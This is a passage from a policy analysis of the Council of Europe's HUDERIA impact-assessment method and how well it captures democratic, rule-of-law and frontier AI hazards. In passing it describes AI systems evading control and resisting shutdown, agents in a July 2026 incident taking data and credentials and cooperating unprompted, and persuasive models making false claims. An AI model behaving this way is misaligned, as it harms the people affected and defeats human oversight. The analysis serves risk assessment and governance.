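The Turing Institute team kept the idea in its 2021 proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, whose first step is to identify the relevant human rights, including "rights proxies for democracy and the rule of law". The committee was more cautious in the text it adopted that December, under which harm to rights can "in some situations" also indicate harm to democracy or the rule of law. The assessor may also consider matters other than rights, such as the system's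 function in a democratic society, whether the public sector uses it, and whether it hampers the principle of legality, the prevention of misuse of power or the independence of judges. According to the Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022), the Secretariat started from those paragraphs when it began to draft the method itself.

The table compares the rights that the 2021 outline proposed as proxies with the main provisions that the April 2026 edition lists under areas 16 and 17.

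| | Proxies in the May 2021 outline | Provisions in the April 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Private and family life; freedom of thought; expression; assembly and association; non-discrimination; free elections | Expression; assembly and association; free elections; taking part in public affairs; access to documents; collective bargaining |
| Rule of law | Equality before the law and non-discrimination; access to justice; fair trial; private life and data protection | Fair trial; effective remedy; good administration; access to documents; rights of defence; compensation; limits on suspending rights in an emergency |

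Nearly everything in the right-hand column is still a right that an individual can claim. The clearest exception is Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which restricts what a government may do when it suspends rights in an emergency. Privacy and non-discrimination are no longer in either list because each now has its own area of concern. Both return in COBRA Resource F, which matches sectors with the areas of concern an assessor should consider. For electoral systems, these are privacy, equality, expression, assembly and democracy, which repeat the 2021 proxies for democracy except for freedom of thought.

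In the 2026 edition, however, the assessor considers democracy itself instead of using rights as a proxy for it. The description of democracy includes parties and the media, and the legal provisions only "may be of relevance". This is an improvement for systemic hazards, because an assessor can record damage to an institution before it affects anyone's rights. But the new edition also drops the 2021 stages that would have produced indicators, and areas 16 and 17 don't replace them, so the assessor has no procedure for measuring this broader subject.

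Resource F also gives assessors few prompts to consider these areas. Of the 35 domains in its sectors, six list democracy, all in the sector on democratic processes, and eight list the rule of law, most of them in policing, justice and politics. Only migration and border control lists either within public administration, and none of the sixteen private-sector domains does, including communication services, finance, and information technology and networks. A careful team would look beyond the list, but a developer who looked up a general-purpose model under information technology would find seven areas of concern that include neither democracy nor the rule of law.

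### Harms that wrong nobody in particular

The argument for listing institutions separately from rights is that some harms damage an institution without wronging any identifiable person. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes three kinds of harm. Individual harm sets back the interests of one person, for example when a biased face-recognition system leads the police to treat someone unfairly because of skin colour. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, here all the people of colour the system scans. Societal harm sets back an interest that everyone shares. Even people the system never scans have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

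Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, gives several reasons why the law deals poorly with societal harm. People may not know that a system has affected them, or the harm to each may be too small to justify going to court. Some will have consented in return for a benefit, as users of free online services do. The damage to society also tends to appear late and to build up from many uses by many organisations, none of which feels responsible. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes a similar gap in EU rules, which concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm and do not cover the cumulative effects of lawful systems.

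Most of the difficulties Smuha describes concern lawsuits. An impact assessment needs no claimant, so it can record a harm for which nobody could sue. But the problem of small harms comes back in another form if the assessor rates a harm by its effect on each person. If ten million voters are each slightly worse informed, the assessor might give the harm a low severity rating even though the election is at serious risk.

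On the opposing view, an assessor can always restate harm to an institution as harm to people who hold rights. A court is valuable because of what it does for people who need it and for people who behave better because it exists. Human rights law already reflects this. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, so when judges lose their independence, everyone whose case comes before them has a complaint. The provision on free elections frames the right in institutional terms, as an undertaking by states to hold elections.

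There is also a practical argument for this view. In its December 2021 text, the Council of Europe called assessment "relatively straightforward" for human rights, because clearly defined and universal obligations exist, and expected it to be harder for democracy and the rule of law. Courts have spent decades working out what a fair trial requires, but nobody has done the same for "society in general", and an assessor who reports harm to democracy without naming a right may be reporting a political opinion. Requiring assessors to say who loses what helps prevent vague warnings.

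Smuha concedes part of this. She writes that most human rights have a societal side, and that people have sometimes used them successfully against society-wide problems, as in the Dutch Urgenda climate case of 2019. But she objects that rights and societal harms often do not match one to one, and that courts usually want proof of individual harm. So the two sides may agree that institutions matter because people do. They disagree about whether an assessor who translates an institutional harm into rights loses something that matters for the decision. Two cases help to answer this.

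### Courts that defer to one system

Suppose all the judges in a country use the same AI system to draft their rulings. They can reject a draft, and in the first year they often do. Five years later they almost never do, because the drafts are usually right and the backlog is long. The rate of wrong rulings has not risen.

The rights complaint is that a litigant whose judge only signs the draft has not had a hearing before a real tribunal. This describes the problem quite well and applies to everybody with a case, but the violation is a matter of degree and almost impossible to show for any one ruling. Each litigant receives a reasoned judgment with a judge's name on it, and the judge may have given that draft some thought. An assessor who examined a thousand files one by one might find nothing worth reporting.

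The loss is easier to see for the courts as a whole. Judges who no longer check the system's drafts cannot tell when it starts to make mistakes. The company that updates the model can change how every court applies the law at once, without a vote in parliament or an appeal. People who never go to court are also worse off, because they rely on judges to restrain the government. Smuha likewise treats the integrity of the justice system as an interest they share. She also doubts that making a system advisory is much of a safeguard when officials have a backlog, because thorough review then causes delay.

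A defender of the rights view can explain all of this in terms of rights. Everyone has a right to an effective remedy, and that right is weaker if judges have stopped thinking for themselves. But someone must notice that the courts have changed before they can restate the change this way, and nobody notices it by going through a list of rights.

HUDERIA should do fairly well here, provided the justice ministry or the courts carry out the assessment. Resource F lists the rule of law under "courts and justice", and area 17 mentions judicial independence and a lack of human oversight. The Council of Europe working group noted in 2021 that people who oversee a system may trust its outcomes and decide without making their own assessment. It added that organisations sometimes hold these people accountable for failures they had no means of seeing, so a judge who signs a decision could be blamed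 for it without having controlled it.

The method's weak point is scale, because if each court assesses its own installation, each finds a modest convenience with some risk of over-reliance. Under the Methodology, the assessor does consider whether a system could add to wider harm to the rule of law when others deploy it alongside systems with similar purposes. A single court cannot judge this without knowing what the other courts have bought. The developer knows, but Resource F does not direct the developer to area 17.

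### A government that can do without its officials

Governments have always needed the cooperation of many people. A leader who wants to rig tax audits against opponents needs inspectors, and some will refuse, delay, resign or talk to a journalist. This need for cooperation is an informal check on power. Constitutions have not had to mention it because until recently no government could avoid it. Suppose a government, without breaking any law, replaces most of its inspectors, caseworkers and police analysts with AI agents that take instructions from the leader's office. Services become faster, and the agents handle people's files at least as well as the staff did.

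The officials who lose their jobs have a complaint about employment. Citizens have lost something else, though on the day of the reform nobody has violated their rights, and if every future leader is honest, nobody ever will. To describe this as a harm to rights-holders, one has to say that their rights are less secure because a later leader could give an unlawful order that no one would be in a position to refuse. That is a risk of a risk, its probability is unknown, and it is the same for everyone in the country.

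A defender of the rights view could also appeal to republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. It holds that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. On this view each citizen is harmed immediately, so the harm to the institution is again a harm to individuals. But the interest in being free from unchecked power is not among the provisions the Council of Europe lists for democracy or the rule of law, so an assessor who started from those provisions would have to go beyond them to consider it.

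The rights view can handle the courts but struggles badly with this case, so naming institutions in area 17 adds to what a rights assessment covers. HUDERIA as written might still not register the hazard. Area 17 mentions the separation of powers and oversight of the executive, which both suggest formal arrangements such as parliamentary committees, auditors and judges. All of these could remain in place after the reform. The two phrases may not cover an individual official's ability to refuse, since an official is not a body with a mandate. The committee's 2021 text included the prevention of misuse of power, which would have fitted this hazard best, but area 17 does not mention it.

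Resource F makes the hazard even harder to notice. It links neither democracy nor the rule of law to the public administration domains that cover benefits, health, infrastructure, emergency services, education and employment. A benefits office buying AI caseworkers would examine privacy, equality and the interests of children, perhaps conscientiously, and other offices would do the same for their own purchases. But no one would assess the combined change, which leaves the government needing a few dozen technicians where it once needed a hundred thousand staff.

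### What an assessor could measure

Checklists and country indices already exist for judging the condition of a country's institutions. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, has a rule of law checklist. The 2021 outline took six core elements of the rule of law from the Venice Commission: legality, legal certainty, a ban on arbitrariness, access to independent courts, respect for human rights, and equality before the law. The World Justice Project, a civil society organisation, scores countries in its Rule of Law Index, and V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, scores many aspects of democracy from the judgements of country experts. Smuha suggests the Rule of Law Index and the European Commission's Rule of Law Report as models for breaking an abstract interest into measurable parts.

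A checklist identifies particular laws and practices to examine but gives no number, while an index gives yearly numbers but may not show why a score has moved. Both describe a whole country, usually after the event, and neither was designed to assess a product. If a score falls in the year when courts adopt an AI system, there may also have been a new government, a judges' strike and a corruption scandal that year, and an index cannot separate their effects. The score could also stay level throughout the five years in which the judges stop checking drafts, because outside experts would see the same courts issuing the same kind of judgment. The working group itself doubted that elements as broad as the Venice Commission's would show, in practice, how a particular AI system affects them.

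Both instruments could still help in a HUDERIA assessment. An index provides a starting point, since the same tool is probably more dangerous in a country where judges are already under pressure. An assessor can also turn a checklist's questions into comparisons. For example, a checklist question about whether judges are independent can lead the assessor to ask whether the AI system would make them less so, and who would gain the influence they lose.

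An assessor who wanted evidence about the system itself would have to measure things closer to it. In the courts, the assessor could insert known errors into a sample of drafts, with safeguards so that no real litigant suffers, and count how many the judges catch. This is a better test than counting how often judges depart from a draft, because a low rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them. If judges caught 80 per cent of the errors in the first year and 30 per cent in the fourth, the assessor would have evidence of deference long before any country index moved. Other useful measures are the share of courts that rely on one supplier and how well a court works for a week with the system switched off.

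For the executive, the assessor could choose a few orders that a bad government might give, such as auditing an opposition party's donors, and count how many officials would have to agree or look away for each order to take effect, both now and under the planned system. A fall from 300 people to five would be a finding about the separation of powers that doesn't depend on the assessor's view of the current government. It would also help to know whether agents can refuse an unlawful instruction, who can change the rules for refusal, and whether auditors receive logs that the leader's office cannot edit.

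These measures are in the spirit of the fourth stage of the 2021 outline, which called for indicators adapted to the application. Unlike the outline's indicators, they track effects on the institution directly rather than through effects on a right. HUDERIA does not suggest them, and equally clean tests are hard to devise for elections and public debate, where many influences act at once.

### Who should judge a state's institutions

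Many HUDERIA assessors will work for companies, and it is odd for a company to decide whether a country's courts are healthy. The company has no mandate to judge this, may know little about the country, and has an interest in the answer if the government is its customer. A supplier that wrote "judicial independence is already weak here, and our product would weaken it further" would probably lose the contract to a less scrupulous competitor.

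Public authorities also have a conflict of interest. In the second case above, the executive buys a system that increases its own power. HUDERIA has users consider whether their institutional position is a source of power or advantage and how this affects what they can see. This is useful for a team of officials, but a government that wants fewer checks on itself will not discover the problem through self-examination.

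A developer can report facts about AI in a state's courts without assessing the state's constitution. It might report that 90 per cent of the courts use one model, that the model changed three times last year, and that judges missed most of the errors planted to test them. Often nobody else has these facts. Someone more independent, with a better claim to speak for the public, can then judge whether they amount to harm. Smuha makes similar proposals, drawn from environmental law. She recommends published impact assessments open to public comment, a public agency that gathers information on AI's effects on society, and a right for anyone to challenge a public decision on AI without proving personal harm. Like pollution, institutional damage accumulates and reaches people who never dealt with whoever caused it, but pollution is much easier to measure, as she acknowledges.

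PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, has affirmed that democratic oversight must continue throughout the life of an AI system and involve private companies. HUDERIA's stakeholder engagement process could make room for such oversight. Its examples of stakeholders are vulnerable and marginalised people, but a team could also invite a judges' association, an ombudsman, a national audit office or opposition parties. One criterion for engagement is that the team communicate its findings publicly where appropriate. However, the engagement process is optional, and a government that had bought AI agents to depend on fewer people would have little reason to invite the opposition.

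## Which frontier hazards the lists of concerns reach

The Council of Europe divides the mapping of impacts into three parts. The assessor first works out whether the system will operate close to decisions or actions that affect people in a relevant sector, then chooses areas of concern, and then describes the impacts in each. Resource F, the list of sectors, helps mainly with the first part, and Resource E, the list of areas, helps mainly with the other two.

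Starting from a sector works well for a benefits office, which makes decisions about claimants, but badly for the gravest frontier hazards, because the people in danger may have no connection with any decision the model informs. An assessor who finds no such decision may stop there, while one who goes straight to the areas of concern might still record the hazard.

Besides democracy and the rule of law, Resource E covers physical and mental integrity and human dignity (area 1), physical liberty and security (2), justice (3), privacy (4), equality (5), thought and religion (6), expression and information (7), assembly and association (8), property (9), education (10), arts, sciences and culture (11), labour (12), health and social protection (13), children (14) and the environment (15). Most of the examples describe an organisation that uses AI on people or handles their data, such as police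 arresting someone because of a false inference (area 2) or an employer tracking staff so closely that work becomes stressful (area 12). The examples under area 15 include the large amount of energy used to train a model and the pollution caused by mining materials for the hardware.

Neither resource mentions weapons, pandemics or mass deaths. Mass deaths would most obviously threaten the right to life, which the Council of Europe lists under areas 1 and 15. But the AI risks it describes under area 1 are opaque decisions, faulty design, and systems that dehumanise or manipulate people.

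Resource F matches equality with 34 of its 35 domains, all except manufacturing, but physical integrity with only 16. The row for vehicle manufacturing and transport infrastructure lists liberty, equality and the environment but not physical integrity, so it would not prompt a company that builds self-driving cars to think about crashes. A sensible car maker would consider crashes anyway, but a gap in the list matters more for less familiar hazards.

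The table traces six hazards through the two resources.

| Hazard | Where an assessor could enter it | How directly the lists name it | What the entry loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Areas 1, 13 and 15 | Only through the right to life and public health | The attacker, and how much the model helps |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Areas 1, 9, 13 and 17 | "Cybersecurity threats" appear once, under area 17 | Failures that spread from one service to another |
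| Loss of human control over an AI system | Split among areas 1, 4, 9 and 17 | Only as weak oversight of particular uses | The common cause, and whether anyone can stop the system |
| Mass manipulation | Area 16, with 1, 4, 6, 7 and 14 | By name, in six areas | Persuasion that works by volume, without deceit |
| AI-assisted seizure of power | Areas 16 and 17, with 2 and 8 | In part, through the separation of powers and behavioural control | The armed forces, and the plan that connects the separate steps |
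| Slow erosion of institutions | Areas 3, 16 and 17 | In part, through judicial independence and public confidence in the courts | Effects that build up across many systems |

### Biological and chemical weapons

A developer might worry that its model could help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. The deaths would belong under area 1, because of the right to life. The strain on hospitals would belong under area 13, whose description includes public health. If the virus also spread among animals, the developer could use area 15, which lists harm to biodiversity as an example.

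The example risks give a developer little help in thinking of any of these entries. The examples under area 13 are biased data, misuse of health records, and over-reliance on AI in diagnoses and benefit decisions, so the developer must already have the hazard in mind when opening the list.

Resource F helps if the assessor thinks of biology first. It matches the domain "biomedical applications, life sciences, epidemiology and healthcare" with eight areas, including 1, 13 and 15. The maker of a specialised protein-design tool would naturally look there, but the developer of a general-purpose model who looked under information technology and networks would find none of those three areas.

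An entry under the right to life also omits two facts the developer needs to decide whether to make the model refuse certain requests, check who its customers are, or conclude that the model makes little difference. The entry records who could die but has no place for the attacker, who is neither the organisation deploying the model nor the person it affects, and it does not show how much the model adds to what the attacker could learn from a textbook.

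Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites research from 2022, before today's frontier models, in which Collaborations Pharmaceuticals examined whether machine learning could help create toxic agents similar to the nerve agent VX. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, takes this as a sign that such models, combined with specialist knowledge, can substantially lower the technical barriers. That is a weaker claim than the one a frontier developer has to assess, which is whether a chatbot could help a novice who lacks that knowledge. HUDERIA would let the developer record either claim, but Resource E would not lead the developer to distinguish between them.

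### Attacks on infrastructure

An attack on a power grid can kill people who depend on ventilators, close hospitals, spoil food and stop payments. An assessor could record these harms under physical integrity, health and property. Resource E mentions cybersecurity only in area 17, among the possible causes of harm to the rule of law.

Resource F treats energy differently depending on who provides it. Under public administration, the domain of infrastructure development and maintenance includes energy management and digital infrastructure. The Council of Europe matches it with eight areas: physical integrity, privacy, equality, thought and religion, property, health, children and the environment. Energy management as a private-sector service has a separate row, matched only with equality and non-discrimination. Resource F would therefore prompt a state-owned grid operator to consider whether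 a failure could kill people, but would prompt a private operator of the same grid only about discrimination. The private row also omits the environment (area 15), although energy use is the first example of harm under that area and Resource F matches the environment with criminal prosecutions.

The drafters may have been thinking of everyday uses, such as software that sets tariffs and charges poorer households more, which would explain the choice of equality. The list is also limited more generally because it sorts AI systems by the sector in which people use them, whereas an attacker uses a model from outside the sector it harms. A frontier developer would reach energy only if it listed possible victims instead of customers and then happened to check the public row.

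The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 fits Resource F's row for information technology fairly well, because the row lists privacy and property and the agents took private data and credentials. If they had got into a water company's control system, the same row would have been a poor guide, because it leaves out physical integrity and health.

Any of these rows would also leave out the connections between services. Kasirzadeh describes how the failure of one power station can overload others and spread through a grid, and how a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in a market. An assessor who goes through Resource F one domain at a time sees a power cut, a payment failure and a hospital closure as three separate impacts. That all three happened on the same afternoon may matter more than any one of them to the people who have to restart everything.

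### Loss of human control

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against their intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it. Kasirzadeh sets out the usual argument for expecting this from very advanced systems. Such a system could have almost any final goal, because high intelligence does not guarantee good aims. Whatever the goal, some intermediate steps would help achieve it, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

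Resource E has no area for the risk that AI escapes its makers' control. It often mentions autonomy, but always the autonomy of people. It also often mentions oversight, usually in connection with decisions about individuals, such as rulings, diagnoses and the management of workers. The closest it comes to a warning about loss of control is in area 9, on property, where the Council of Europe observes that, without human oversight, rapid advances in AI could outpace the law and leave gaps in the protection of property rights.

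An assessor can still record what an uncontrolled system might do. Deaths go under area 1, stolen data under area 4, damaged or seized assets under area 9, and interference with government under area 17. But nothing in these entries shows that they share a cause. If an assessor treats them as separate risks, each looks like a small problem because it is unlikely, even though one failure could cause all four harms at once.

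HUDERIA partly remedies this in the first step of its risk and impact assessment, where the assessor considers how each impact could come about and can trace several entries back to the same failure of control. The assessor reaches this step only if triage has sent the system on for further assessment.

Under HUDERIA's areas of concern, an accurate entry made after the July incident would read "privacy and data protection: some private data and credentials taken". It would omit that the agents cooperated without being told to, which matters more than the data to anyone worried about loss of control.

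### Mass manipulation

Of the six hazards, Resource E covers manipulation best, mentioning it under physical and mental integrity, privacy, freedom of thought and religion, freedom of expression, children's rights, and democracy.

There is also good evidence that AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The team included researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

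In the first two experiments, the models moved people's ratings by about 14 points more than the control chat did. They beat randomly chosen online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a third experiment, the models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

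To close the gap, the researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This did not significantly improve the debaters' results, and the models stayed 4.1 points ahead. Slowing a model to human typing speed and limiting it to messages of human length did remove the lead. At full speed a model made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

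In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the model increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the team recontacted participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that their participants were online volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation, which is hard to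 arrange outside a paid survey. The effect of a single chat is therefore weak evidence of mass manipulation. The danger depends on how often people talk to AI systems, which the developer of a popular chatbot is well placed to measure.

The results fit awkwardly with area 16's examples of disinformation, manipulation and intimidation. The models in these experiments tried to persuade by giving information, some of it false, but accurate claims worked about as well. A model that wins an argument because nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes may not be deceiving anyone, and it is unclear whether it is manipulating them. The description of area 16 fits better because it includes fair access to public debate and meaningful participation in it. If only one side in a referendum has such a model, the debate is unfair even if everything the model writes is true.

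Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides use the best models, influence could pass to the companies that supply them, since those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. This is one form of the market power that areas 16 and 17 do not prompt a developer to record.

### AI-assisted seizure of power

The hazard here is that a small group uses AI to seize or keep control of a state unlawfully. Soldiers, police, intelligence officers and civilian officials can restrain such a group by refusing orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that security forces may also overthrow a government, or let others do so, if it antagonises them or does too much harm to the communities they come from. The paper argues that AI could weaken both restraints, and that AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before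 they grow.

The loss of these restraints is even harder to place in HUDERIA than the replacement of civilian officials, because Resource F has no sector for defence or intelligence. The nearest domains are policing and, in the private sector, security and public safety. The policing row lists eleven areas, including the rule of law and freedom of assembly, but not democracy. The private security row lists neither democracy nor the rule of law.

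The Framework Convention's exclusions for defence and national security probably explain the missing sectors. A defence ministry using HUDERIA would have to write its own row.

Other areas cover parts of the hazard that a group could use AI to take power. Under area 2, the Council of Europe warns that authorities may use AI for mass surveillance. Under area 8 it mentions the surveillance of people who attend meetings, and under area 16 the screening of political candidates. An assessor could enter each tool the group might use, such as a camera network, a list of protesters or a fleet of armed drones. Each may have a lawful purpose and a satisfactory assessment, but no area prompts the assessor to consider what one group could do with all of them.

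People who plan a coup do not fill in impact assessments, which limits what HUDERIA can do here, but their suppliers are more likely to complete one. A company that sells AI agents to an interior ministry can test whether the agents would refuse an unlawful order. Area 17 gives the company a reason to record the result, though its wish to keep the customer is a reason not to.

### Slow harms with no single culprit

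Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a process that is slower than a coup and needs no plotters. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. More importantly, the systems need human work and thought to run. For example, shoppers can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and most have money because somebody needs their labour. Labour's share of US national income has stayed at about 60 per cent for over a century.

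If AI systems do most of the work, this dependence ends. Companies that keep strict human oversight may lose to competitors that do not, and states may fear falling behind their rivals. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less need to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore the public. Problems in one system also spread to the others, as when companies use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

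The result may look like success for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy, services improve and crime falls, but human choices have less and less influence on what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be permanent, and regard it as a catastrophe even if living standards never fall.

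Kasirzadeh also describes a gradual catastrophe, but hers results from damage. She contrasts a "decisive" path, in which one abrupt event causes the harm, with an "accumulative" path, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

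She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, surveillance has made people cautious about what they say, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with, so a shock that a healthier society could survive might cause this one to collapse.

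Almost every ingredient of Kasirzadeh's scenario is a harm listed in Resource E: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, job losses and violations of rights. A conscientious HUDERIA assessor would record most of these harms and miss only how they combine. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, there may be no harms to record. Most people would call it an improvement when a company replaces its buyers with AI agents, or when a ministry gets faster answers from a model than from its staff. Area 12 does include job displacement as a risk, so the assessor could record the lost jobs, but the influence people lose along with those jobs has no area of its own.

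Neither account is a forecast, and both depend on contested assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique of both, argues that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is also weaker if governments redistribute income on a very large scale, since people without jobs would still have money to spend. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may compete across nearly all thinking. Whether that is true is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between occupations.

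### The questions on cumulative effects

HUDERIA does have questions about harms that build up. They come under scope in the risk and impact assessment, and the first concerns time. The assessor considers whether the system has cumulative or aggregate impacts, on people now and in future, that go beyond those already identified. The Council of Europe then suggests three "big picture" questions:

- Could the system contribute to wider harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law when organisations coordinate it with other systems that have similar functions, or use them in tandem?
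- Could it reinforce long-standing social harm, with knock-on effects for the people concerned?
- Could it contribute to wider aggregate harm, for example to the environment or public health, in combination with other systems that may have similar impacts?

The first question would cover the case of the courts, since all the judges use the same kind of drafting tool. It would cover gradual disempowerment less easily, because a trading system, a benefits agent and a news summariser have different functions. The third question is wider because it depends on similar impacts rather than similar functions. An assessor could use it to record that all three systems reduce the need for human judgement. Its examples, environment and public health, are unlikely to suggest this answer, but they fit Kasirzadeh's comparison with greenhouse gases.

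The bigger weakness is that the questions come only after triage, which may already have ended the assessment. Ending early is sensible for a parking app. But slow harms consist largely of impacts that are insignificant one at a time, so the systems for which these questions matter most are among the most likely to be screened out before anyone considers them. Moving the three questions into COBRA would take little effort, and users are already free to do so.

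### Whether one developer could answer them

A frontier developer has some of the information needed to answer the questions. It knows roughly how many organisations use its model, and that a faulty update would reach all of them on the same day. Kasirzadeh describes how errors can spread when other systems build on one AI system's output. A developer can study such spread among its own customers better than any outsider can. A developer with a larger market share has more of the information needed.

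An AI developer does not know what its competitors' customers are doing, or whether a ministry that bought its agents has kept the staff who could take over if they failed. It also cannot see how effects in different parts of society reinforce one another, which is the central claim of both theories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and the work of many agents. According to the paper, much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, through the way society adopts AI and provides for people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues likewise hold that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

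Developers may also be tempted to give true but useless answers. Each can write that its own contribution is small and that customers would buy from a competitor if it withdrew. Both statements may be correct for every company in the market, and an oil company could say the same about its emissions.

Climate policy deals with this by adding up the tonnes of carbon dioxide that each emitter reports and comparing the total with a limit. Disempowerment has no agreed unit, and Kulveit and colleagues list estimating its extent as work still to be done. Labour's share of national income is a possible measure, but it moves slowly, covers a whole country and changes for many reasons besides AI.

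A developer could supply more direct figures, such as how many tasks its agents finish without a person checking the result, in which sectors, and how many of its customers have no other way to do the work. None of these figures measures human influence, and a high number may be harmless in a warehouse but worrying in a parliament. They would still allow comparisons between companies and years. If HUDERIA's documentation templates, due in 2027, included the same few figures for every developer, a regulator or statistical office could add them up and attempt an answer that no single company can give.

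## Rating scale, scope, reversibility and probability

An assessor who has recorded a catastrophic hazard still has to rate it, and the rating strongly influences what happens next. Under HUDERIA, the assessor makes a first estimate while mapping the impacts, just before triage, and a fuller one in the risk and impact assessment if triage refers the system to that stage. Both estimates use the same four variables: scale, scope, reversibility and probability.

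### What the four variables measure

Scale is how serious a harm would be. The alternative term, "gravity", is clearer, because in question A.3.1 the Council of Europe also uses "scale" for reach, to distinguish local from national and global populations. When rating scale, the assessor considers who could suffer most from the harm and what makes them vulnerable. For example, a wrongly stopped benefit payment may be a nuisance to someone with savings but lead to eviction for someone without.

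Scope is how many people a harm affects and over what time. It includes exposure, the share of a group that the harm reaches. The Council of Europe gives the example of people on low incomes, who may be highly exposed to faults in a model that allocates public benefits. Exposure is useful for small populations because a hazard that could wipe out a whole community of 3,000 people would look minor by headcount alone.

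Reversibility is how fully the people affected could be restored to their situation before the harm, or to an equivalent one. It depends on how much effort recovery would take, which differs between people, since vulnerable groups often have fewer resources for recovering. Probability is the likelihood that the harm will happen, which the assessor may estimate from data, expert judgement or knowledge of the setting.

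Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity, and probability is a separate factor. National law or policy may define any of the four in more detail.

### Severity in the UN Guiding Principles

These variables are older than HUDERIA. The Council of Europe's web page introducing the method describes them as established concepts, and a note in the Methodology traces severity to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, among other sources. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed these 31 principles in June 2011. They are not legally binding, but they are the main international statement of companies' responsibilities to people whose rights they affect.

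Principle 14 is mostly about company size. A small firm may use simpler procedures than a large one, but the United Nations adds in its commentary that some small firms can cause severe harm and need measures that match it. It judges severity by the "scale, scope and irremediable character" of the impacts. A start-up with a dozen staff and a dangerous model could not use its size to justify weaker measures.

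Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should begin with the most severe harms and with those that delay would make irremediable. It must still address the lesser harms afterwards. A death is irremediable whenever it happens, which makes it severe. Other harms can be remedied at first but become irremediable with delay. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a United Nations guide to the principles, gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers, who may have moved away to find other work by the time the company offers them their jobs back.

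The 2012 guide calls severity, rather than probability, the "predominant factor" in human rights risk. Any one of the three characteristics can be enough to make an impact severe, and a low probability alone does not justify giving a severe impact less priority. One of the guide's questions for companies is whether their systems treat a severe potential impact as a priority "regardless of its probability". The guide also covers mass killing. The United Nations notes that companies have faced charges of complicity over allegations that they supplied chemicals others used for genocide. A developer whose model helps someone make a chemical weapon is in a fairly similar position, although legal complicity usually requires knowing assistance.

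Under this rule, a developer would put a catastrophic hazard near the top of its list, provided it had identified the hazard. The United Nations treats severity as relative to the other impacts a company has found, so a company that has found only minor harms puts the worst of those first.

The Council of Europe adopted the UN's definition of severity but not its rule that severity counts for more than probability. Under the Council's guidance on the mitigation plan, a team may need to set priorities when, for example, delay could make a harm less reversible. The team then sets them by "the relative probability and severity of the impacts", and neither factor takes precedence.

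### No formula in the adopted text

Unlike the 2021 proposal, the adopted text of HUDERIA does not give each risk a score, and it contains no matrix or formula. The Council of Europe writes that "consideration may be given" to a method for combining the variables. Authorities or project teams choose the method, which could be quantitative or semi-quantitative, a risk matrix (a grid with severity along one side and probability along the other), or a set of rules in words. The Methodology's sample layout for the results has a column headed "result of assessment", where a team could enter a number, a colour or a paragraph.

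A team may also carry the four ratings forward separately instead of combining them. This may be the most honest choice for a hazard that is extremely grave and very uncertain, because a middling combined score could describe either a moderate harm that is likely or a terrible one that will probably never happen.

The COBRA Resources omit Resource D. A note to the table of contents mentions the omission but does not give the resource's title or subject, or the reason for leaving it out, so it is unclear whether Resource D was a scoring tool.

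### The Risk Index Number of 2021

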